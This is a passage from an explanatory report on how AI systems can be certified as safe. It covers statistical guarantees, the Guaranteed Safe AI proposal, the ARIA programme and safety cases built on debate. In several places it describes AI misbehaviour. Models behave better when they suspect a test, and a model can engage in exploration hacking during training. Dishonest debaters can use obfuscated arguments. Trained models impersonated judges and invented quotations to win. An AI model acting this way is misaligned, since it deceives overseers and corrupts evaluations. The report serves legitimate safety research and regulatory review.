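With 99 past patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the new patient is just like the others, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% probability of being in the first 90 places, which puts the diagnosis on the list. The proof works for any model, but a bad model gives long lists.

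The proof requires *exchangeability*: shuffling the old and new patients must not change the probability of the data. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but a new scanner or a new disease can still violate it. For a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, the method also needs about a billion past patients. With fewer, the position $k$ would be beyond the end of the ranking, and the system would have to list every possible diagnosis.

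The 90% is an average over all patients. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 92% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 72% of the rest, the overall figure is

$$0.9 \times 92\% + 0.1 \times 72\% = 90\% .$$

The guarantee holds even though patients in the smaller group are three and a half times as likely to get a list without their diagnosis. The hospital can calibrate each group separately if it knows in advance which groups matter and has enough patients in each. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 past patients, one hospital's system may easily list the correct diagnosis for 86% or 94% of future patients instead. A regulator should ask for the calibration sample size and the results by group.

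### Certificates for attacks and for conversations

RoMA deals with random changes, and Levy and Perl say it does not cover attackers. *PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) certifies image classifiers against a specific attack program. The authority sets $\alpha$, the largest acceptable share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and $\zeta$, the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring the model safe. The tester runs the attack on a fresh sample of pictures and declares the model safe only if the results would be sufficiently unlikely for a model whose attack success rate exceeds $\alpha$.

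Many attacks have settings that attackers can adjust, such as how far to change the picture at each step. Liu and colleagues require the model to be safe for all settings in a fixed range and use a search algorithm to find the worst ones without trying them all. This is closer to real security than testing with random noise, but the certificate does not cover attacks invented later, whereas randomized smoothing covers every attack within its radius. PROSAC counts only the pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack, so, like gRoMA, it needs a separate error rate.

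For language models, *Controllable AI* proposes certificates for what a user can make a model do. The tester divides some property of the output, such as how formal the text is, into $Q$ ranges, and then runs many conversations with randomly chosen user messages. Any range that comes up is reachable. To find every range that a random conversation reaches with probability at least $\varepsilon$, with an overall error probability of at most $\delta$, the tester needs

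$$J \ge \max\left(Q,\; \frac{\ln(\delta/Q)}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

conversations. For 20 ranges, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, that is 597.

In one experiment with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, users who gave feedback over five turns could reach barely half of the formality scale. This result is useful to a buyer who needs formal letters, but it is weak evidence that a harmful output is impossible. An output that random messages produce once in a million conversations will almost certainly not appear in 597, yet a determined user may find a message that produces it. The paper's certificate for many starting prompts also depends on the distribution from which the tester draws them.

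### When real use differs from the test

All these certificates, like the generalisation bounds for aircraft networks, assume that the tester's cases resemble those in real use. Drift gradually breaks this assumption. In the hospital example, if the smaller group grows from a tenth of patients to half, the share of lists that contain the right diagnosis falls from 90% to 82%, although the system has not changed. The hospital can notice this drop if it keeps checking diagnoses.

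People who choose their inputs can deliberately break the assumption that future cases will resemble the tested ones. A fraud detector may miss only one in 10,000 of last year's frauds, but criminals who find the kind it misses will keep committing it. The certified rate is then a poor guide to next year's losses.

Language models pose a problem that pumps and brakes do not, because a model may react to being tested. Measurements in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can tell tests from real use much better than chance. Some mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, and some behave better when they suspect one. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The size of the effect varies widely between models and tests, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily change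 its behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 95% of the tests, the measured failure rate is 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. More samples would make the tester more confident in the 0.05% figure without bringing it closer to the true rate.

Testers can make it harder for the model to recognise a test by taking inputs from recent real use, with users' consent, instead of writing new ones. They can also measure whether the model can tell test inputs from real ones, and report the result with the failure rate. After release, an auditor can check a random sample of real cases, which also catches drift. But this check finds failures only after they have happened, so it suits a customer service assistant much better than a system whose first serious failure could kill people.

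## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Sampling real cases finds failures only after they happen. The alternative is to check every action before it takes effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this with mathematical guarantees, even for AI systems more intelligent than people.

The framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The 2017 proofs about aircraft networks covered only single outputs, so they did not rule out the collisions. With a world model, a proof can cover what happens to the aircraft. The AI system can remain a black box, because its output takes effect only if it passes the verifier's check.

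The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong in any one step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.86% over a day but only 59% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approvals that expire, after which the system must get a new approval or move to a safe state.

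### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if built successfully. The three scales are separate, so a 5 in one column does not correspond to a 5 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
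| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with scientists' models | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated attacks based on the system's outputs |
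| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have all audited | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for broad safety properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known coverage after a finite time |
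| 9 | – | – | A reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length and people need to understand only that code. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

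### An invented example: a water tank

Suppose an AI system at a waterworks decides when to pump water into a tank, aiming to use cheap electricity. The specification is that the water must stay between 1 metre, the minimum for fire hydrants, and 5 metres, where the tank overflows. In minute $t$ the pump raises the level by $u_t$ metres and customers lower it by $d_t$. The world model is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + u_t - d_t, \qquad 0 \le d_t \le 0.06 .$$

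The model assumes only that people never lower the water level by more than 6 cm a minute. It does not predict how much they will use, so the proof has to hold for every rate within that limit.

The AI system submits a pumping plan, and the verifier checks two extreme cases for every minute $t$ of it. The tank must not overflow if nobody uses any water, and it must not run low if everybody uses as much as possible:

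$$h_0 + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} u_s \le 5, \qquad h_0 + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} u_s - 0.06\,t \ge 1 .$$

The completed list of inequalities is the proof certificate, which anyone can check with a calculator. For example, a plan might start with the water at 3 metres and add 3 cm every minute. After 66 minutes the level is 4.98 metres if nobody has used water and 1.02 metres if use has been at its maximum, so the plan passes. After 67 minutes the two cases are 4.02 metres apart, which is more than the 4 metres between the limits, so no fixed plan of that length can pass. The AI system has to measure the level and submit a new plan before then.

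A monitor checks the world model while the system runs. Each minute, it works out $d_t$ from the measured levels. If the result is outside the range, the monitor hands control to a simple backup that pumps at full speed when the tank is low and calls an engineer.

Suppose the pump can add at most 10 cm a minute and a burst main drains 15 cm a minute. The level then falls by 5 cm a minute even with the pump at full speed. From 3 metres, the engineer has about 40 minutes to close a valve, but from 1.2 metres, she has only four. Monitoring therefore helps only if the approved plans leave the engineer enough time to act. The waterworks could require every plan to keep the level above 2 metres, which would give her about 20 minutes.

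Backups are harder to design for other machines. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be unsafe, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state.

### What a regulator would receive

| Item | What the regulator can check itself | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Whether years of meter records stay below 6 cm a minute | A large fire may need more water than any on record |
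| Specification | Whether water engineers agree with the two limits | It may omit a hazard |
| Certificate and proof checker | Whether the certificate passes on the regulator's own computer | The checker may have a bug |
| Monitor and backup | Whether the backup takes over when inspectors open enough hydrants | The level sensor may fail in a way nobody tested |
| Software version | Whether the installed software matches the proved version | Somebody may change it after the inspection |

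Dalrymple and colleagues compare their proposal to practice in other safety-critical industries, where developers must state every assumption behind their safety calculations and regulators can challenge each one. They also want the acceptable level of risk to be decided through public deliberation if possible, rather than by the developer.

Critics respond that such a proof would be much harder to rely on than an ordinary mathematical one. Inspectors might have to take a machine apart to confirm that it is the one the proof describes, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which system is answering. Defenders propose cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but in *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's plan from May 2026, Ammann lists the problem among the questions that still need work.

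### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Another objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. Developers of self-driving cars already use formal methods, but they have not proved that their cars will never crash.

Critics consider biology even harder. One example in the 2024 paper is an AI system that verifies whether the risk of a DNA sequence being used harmfully is below a set limit. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, a model might have to simulate years of activity in the body's 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, said that a similar proposal for DNA synthesis machines would require "a thousand years of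 progress in microbiology".

Defenders reply that a guarantee does not require an exact prediction. A synthesis machine could be limited to sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, with a proof that it makes no others. A more ambitious version would reject any viral sequence coding for a protein that might help a virus enter human cells. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, but this would not invalidate the guarantee.

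The list of harmless sequences is a good answer to the critics, but relying on it means abandoning the claim they attacked. The proof would cover the machine, and biologists would still have to decide which sequences are harmless. The ambitious version needs a test that never misses a dangerous protein, a much higher standard than predicting most of them correctly.

A world model also needs data about the starting state. Critics give the example of a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain. The map filled 1.4 petabytes and still needed correcting by hand. A safety proof that needed this much detail about everyone it protects would be infeasible.

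The proof for the tank needs far less information. It uses the current water level but nothing about individual households, because the range from 0 to 6 cm covers anything they might do. If the waterworks learned that customers always use at least 2 cm a minute, this more accurate model would let it approve plans of up to 100 minutes instead of 66, but the guarantee from the rougher model was already true.

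A model cannot allow for every possible failure. If the waterworks always had to allow for a burst main, it could not guarantee the water level for long, because a burst main drains water faster than the pump can replace it. The practical solution is to assume that no main bursts and use the monitor to detect any burst that occurs.

Chaotic systems are also difficult, because small uncertainties grow quickly. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, an initial 0.1% grows to about 100% in ten steps, and measuring ten times more precisely delays this by only about three steps. Fresh measurements help if there is enough time to act between them. Defenders of the approach accept that it is best for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and do not recommend it for making chatbots safe.

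### Does the world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects more generally that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer developers to spend that time listing possible threats and asking directly whether each is a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model makes explicit. How much this helps depends on the application. At the waterworks, the question "Is this AI system safe?" becomes "Do customers ever use more than 6 cm a minute?", which can largely be answered from meter records. If the claim is that a chatbot never manipulates anyone, the world model has to include human psychology, which is no easier to check than the chatbot.

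Learning the world model from data adds a further problem, because accurate predictions are not enough for a safety argument. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such arguments often depend on what happens when somebody deliberately changes the conditions. Suppose the waterworks has always pumped at night, when people use little water. A model trained on its records may predict demand well by associating pumping with low demand. If the AI system then starts pumping in the morning, when people use a lot of water, the model will still predict low demand.

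Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification tools. This is a good objection to proofs about the network itself, but it does not apply to the tank example, where the verifier checks only the pumping plan. Similarly, the dose limiter in the invented pump checks only the requested dose.

Some critics also ask why a system with a guarantee would need monitoring. It needs monitoring because the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks one of the conditions. But the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" can be misleading, because a member of the public would not expect the guarantee to exclude events such as a burst water main.

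### The ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme to test these ideas since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was its original director and is now an adviser. Nora Ammann, a co-author, has replaced him as director.

ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a specification. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through such gatekeepers.

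The plan has changed twice. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. According to Ammann, the money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier version of the programme's page, says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a serious setback for the gatekeeper idea, because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can also use without one. Hatfield-Dodds had given a related warning that anyone can make an advice-only AI act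 by connecting it to a robot and repeatedly asking it what to do next.

The new focus has its own budget of £20 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a May call for proposals, describes three to six teams that will build security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, the teams spend six weeks building the software and proving it, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and the last week is for review. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can inspect them.

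One suggested target is the software that decides which devices may connect to each other on a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices can reach a protected machine, including after an administrator withdraws a device's access. It would assume that the encryption works and that the service that identifies users is honest. ARIA also excludes trickery, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from the attacks it wants to eliminate, so such a proof would not have stopped EUCLEAK.

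The programme has produced little so far. In early December 2026 ARIA had not announced the cybersecurity teams, although Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 30 November as the date for notifying applicants in the autumn round. The best-developed physical application on the programme's page concerns drug supply chains. The team behind it interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply chain, and ARIA says it is working with companies to build and test products. *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026), an account by the head of the company that leads the project, presents probabilistic proofs of safety as a future extension of the company's software.

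Supporters' best evidence is still HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including seL4, withstood expert attacks on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. This shows that proofs can protect software from hackers. Critics' main doubt is about modelling the physical world, and ARIA's programme will do less to settle that doubt now that it has moved to cybersecurity.

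### What AI-written proofs change

The labour required for formal verification used to be a strong objection to the proposal. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly a line and a half per person per working day. But in a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

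AI has since gone much further. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked, AI-written proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. The other half, which concerns the mass of the theory's lightest particle, was still open in late November. Proofs about large programs involve far more cases and fewer deep ideas, but a shortage of human experts is no longer a good reason to dismiss them.

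The proof checker's correctness also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. An AI system that makes millions of attempts may find a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid proof, even if nobody intended the system to look for one. ARIA therefore includes proof checkers among the software that its teams could verify.

Even with AI, people must still judge whether a formal statement means what they think it means. A computer could confirm that OpenAI's proof established its formal statement, but it took subject experts to judge whether that statement was the one physicists and mathematicians cared about. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the result, which no proof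 checker would have detected.

The committee had an advantage that regulators usually lack. Mathematicians had agreed decades earlier on the kind of axioms a quantum field theory should satisfy, and the official description of the prize problem refers to them. Nobody has comparable axioms for "harm to a patient" or "a safe water supply".

Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is funding tools to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. In the tank example, such a tool might reveal that the specification omits water quality. Water loses chlorine over time, and at the same rate of use it stays in a nearly full tank about five times as long as in one near the lower limit. Every pumping plan could therefore pass the verifier while customers received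 poorly disinfected water. An AI system could prove that new plans meet a limit on the water's age, but a water engineer would have to set the limit.

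## A safety case for a language model built on debate

A verifier can check a pumping plan because engineers can write down the limits for the water level. No one can do this for good research, so people have to judge an AI system's research themselves, which becomes difficult once the system is better at research than they are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for such a system. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Their sketch relies on a training method called debate, and a theorem about debate supports one part of the argument.

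### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue about an answer, a person or a weaker model decides which copy is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

Suppose one copy, the defender, claims that an argument with a billion steps is correct. No judge could read it all. But the other copy, the critic, can say which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 30 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

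Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they require, shows how hard a question debate can settle. If the debaters play perfectly and the judge can cross-examine them, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle any question in a class called NEXP. The full justification for an answer in this class can be exponentially long, so for a 100-bit question it might take $2^{100}$ steps.

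This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any mistake that exists, neither of which is true of real models. Beth Barnes's *Debate update* (2020) reports that experiments with human debaters revealed the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

For example, suppose $x$ is the product of two large secret primes, like an RSA key. The defender falsely claims that $x$ is prime. It splits the candidates for the smaller factor into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that $x$ is not prime, so they know one of these claims must be false. But to know which one, the critic would have to factor $x$. If it guesses at each split, it picks the false claim 30 times in a row in about one in a billion debates.

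### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic an easier task. A *prover* splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. In the next round the prover splits that subclaim, and so on until a person judges the final one. In each round the prover scores points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and more points for a larger error.

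Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither copy can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from the mistake, even though the estimator never finds it.

An honest prover can still win against a dishonest estimator, because the estimator's false probabilities eventually contradict either its later answers or the person's verdict. Later rounds are worth more points, so the prover can make up for earlier losses.

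This works only if the argument is *stable*. If each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most $\rho\,\epsilon$ of being wrong, for some fairly small number $\rho$. Take the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when a share $s$ of them does. Overturning the majority requires a share $s - \tfrac12$ to be wrong. If these are a random selection from the favourable studies, each has a probability of $(s-\tfrac12)/s$ of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to flip. Therefore

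$$\rho = \frac{s}{s - \frac12},$$

which is 4 if two-thirds of the studies are favourable and 51 if 51% are. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 1,000. Long mathematical proofs are thus a bad fit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those parts of an argument to a proof checker.

The theorem says that at equilibrium the prover answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$. Here, equilibrium means that the prover cannot do noticeably better, given that the estimator will respond as well as it can. The prover must also know the answers to its own subclaims. This condition and stability may each fail on at most a share

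$$\frac{\epsilon}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

of questions, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. For an error rate below 5%, with $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is about 1 question in 410,000. Training has to come equally close to equilibrium, in a game whose last round alone can be worth a full point.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol with a stronger guarantee. The critic can win at once by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it can calculate. If the defender falsely claims that two-thirds of studies support a majority verdict, it must have misreported at least a quarter of the studies it counts as favourable, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these. Over five levels the chance falls to 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100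 debates would expose the flaw with 95% probability.

This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can be substantially more efficient if it treats human judgement as a black box. Both protocols still assume that the person judges the final subclaim correctly.

### The four claims

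In the sketch, an AI company gives research tasks to an agent in an offline data centre. In about 12 hours, the agent does one to two weeks of human work and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. Another copy of the model advises the researchers but cannot run code. The sketch focuses on the danger that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking results. It defines honesty as giving correct answers.

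| Claim | What it requires | Present basis |
|---|---|---|
| The game rewards honesty | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Proof, under the theorem's conditions |
| The game rewards honesty | Examining every argument would lead to the truth, given good human judges | Theoretical arguments and mixed experiments |
| The game rewards honesty | Most relevant arguments are stable | Neither yet |
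| The model has learned to play well | Good strategies exist at a realistic computing cost | Proof, with a large cost bound |
| The model has learned to play well | Training has levelled off | Experiment |
| The model has learned to play well | It has levelled off at honest play | Neither yet |
| Honesty persists in deployment | Continued training corrects any drift | Neither yet |
| The setting tolerates some errors | Sabotage takes many bad actions, more than the agent can take | Neither yet, apart from a calculation that needs the true error rate |

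Debate could go wrong even if every argument were examined. A debater might define a word differently in two branches, so that each subclaim looks true but the whole argument is invalid. Some true claims are also hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's judgement that a project will fail.

For the claim that the model has learned to play well, the main worry is *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that would expose its own dishonest answers. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards in this way, but they do not know how to get it. They also say their view that exploration hacking is the main danger is mostly a hunch, and they leave that evidence box blank.

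The company keeps running debates about the agent's actions and retraining it on the results, which is supposed to keep the agent honest. This works only if the agent can do little damage before the next update. As an extra precaution, a separately trained checker debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. A paper with misleading but technically true statements might still pass.

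Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally to how AI safety cases are used. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify a system after it has been developed. The objection is fair, although the sketch has at least helped to set UK AISI's research agenda. AISI expects guarantees of this kind to be one piece of a safety case, alongside tests of the model's behaviour and internal workings.

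### What experiments have found

Debate has helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about stories that only the debaters could read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found more mixed results that year when judges had the same information as the debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, many of the people in the experiment started with a false belief about the topic.

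| Experiment | Judge | Correct without or before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker models | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The improvement for people is real, but they still did only a little better than a coin toss. A single AI adviser did not help them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

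Human judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the culprit. The study used only four stories and kept debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But a model trained on millions of verdicts would have many chances to find such tricks.

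These experiments tested debate without training the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

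This is the best evidence so far that debate can help in training, but the critic also learned tricks. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the other copy's solution. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome unless the rules restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the problem but also left less room to explain subtle errors.

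The experiment did not use prover-estimator debate, but Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on that game in *When Debate Fails*. Their models settled into strategies that exploited weak estimators or conveyed no useful information. The theorem describes the equilibrium but does not show that ordinary training will reach it.

### Could a reviewer test the theorem's conditions?

A reviewer should start with the proof. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error, since corrected. The reviewer could reasonably ask for a machine-checked version, because AI has made such proofs much easier to produce.

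Stability is the easiest condition to test if the debaters agree in advance on how subclaims combine. For a majority vote, the reviewer can calculate $\rho$ directly. Li and colleagues' protocol requires the critic to check every argument, so nobody has to assume stability in advance. For an ordinary written argument, somebody must first decide how much each piece of evidence counts.

It is harder to test whether the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims. The reviewer can try questions with known answers, but the model may know less about open research problems. UK AISI has asked researchers to build a set of questions on which a dishonest model could use obfuscated arguments. Researchers could at least use this set to test whether a protocol resists such arguments in practice.

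Sampling cannot show that the theorem's conditions hold at the required level. To show with 95% confidence that they fail on no more than 1 question in 410,000, a reviewer would need about 1.2 million independent questions with no failures, and experts would have to check the subclaims in each. A reviewer would do better to measure the model's error rate directly where answers are known, and to treat the theorem as a reason to expect similar results on other questions.

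The company could test for equilibrium by freezing the prover and training only its opponent. If the prover's score then drops sharply, the prover was not playing as well as it seemed. Kenton and colleagues ran a related check by matching earlier versions of their debaters against later ones. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, yet a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Stable play is therefore weak evidence of honesty, especially as a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

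The human judges need testing as well, preferably against debaters that try to mislead them. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to cancel out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones.

### How doubt about one claim affects the rest

Suppose a reviewer puts these invented probabilities on the four claims: 90% that the game rewards honesty, 70% that the model has learned to play well, 90% that honesty persists and 95% that the setting tolerates the remaining errors. Multiplying them gives

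$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.54 .$$

This figure assumes that the four claims are independent, and they probably are not. A model that held back in training might also change its behaviour in deployment and make its errors when they would do the most damage, so three claims could fail together. From the four numbers alone, we can conclude only that the probability of all four claims holding is between 45%, if no two claims ever fail together, and 70%, if the other claims fail only when the least likely one does.

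Nor is 54% the probability that the system is safe. A system can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong. If the reviewer thinks this is 80% likely whenever a claim fails, the probability of safety rises to

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.8 \approx 0.91 .$$

But 37 of those 91 percentage points come from the reviewer's general optimism, not from the safety case. Even that figure rests on the assumption that the system is safe whenever all four claims hold, so it leaves out any danger nobody listed.

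Treating each claim as simply true or false also hides how a modest mistake about how often the agent takes bad actions, which depends on the first three claims, can invalidate the fourth. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. If each action independently has a 2% probability of being bad, the chance of reaching 50 is less than one in ten million. If that probability is 5%, the chance of reaching 50 is about even.

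Independence is also doubtful, because the theorem limits only the average error rate. An agent could make no errors in 19 runs and 400 in the twentieth and still average 2%. A reviewer should ask for the error rate in the worst plausible run as well as the average, and for evidence that retraining would interrupt such a run in time.

### Who could receive such a case in late 2026?

Companies could write a case like this under their own policies. Buhl and colleagues note that by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents.

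The EU's AI Office is the closest fit among official recipients. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to send the office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A conditional theorem suits that format. The code mentions techniques with quantitative safety guarantees as one possible safeguard but does not require a proof.

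California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess such risks when models are used internally. The second requirement is relevant to the sketch because its agent is used only inside the company. The law does not require a proof either, and a summary would probably be too short to let a reviewer check one.

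In early December 2026, three major proposals were before the US Congress or circulating as drafts. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The article doesn't describe any requirement for proofs. One of the drafts, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could ask to see a frozen prover tested against a newly trained opponent.
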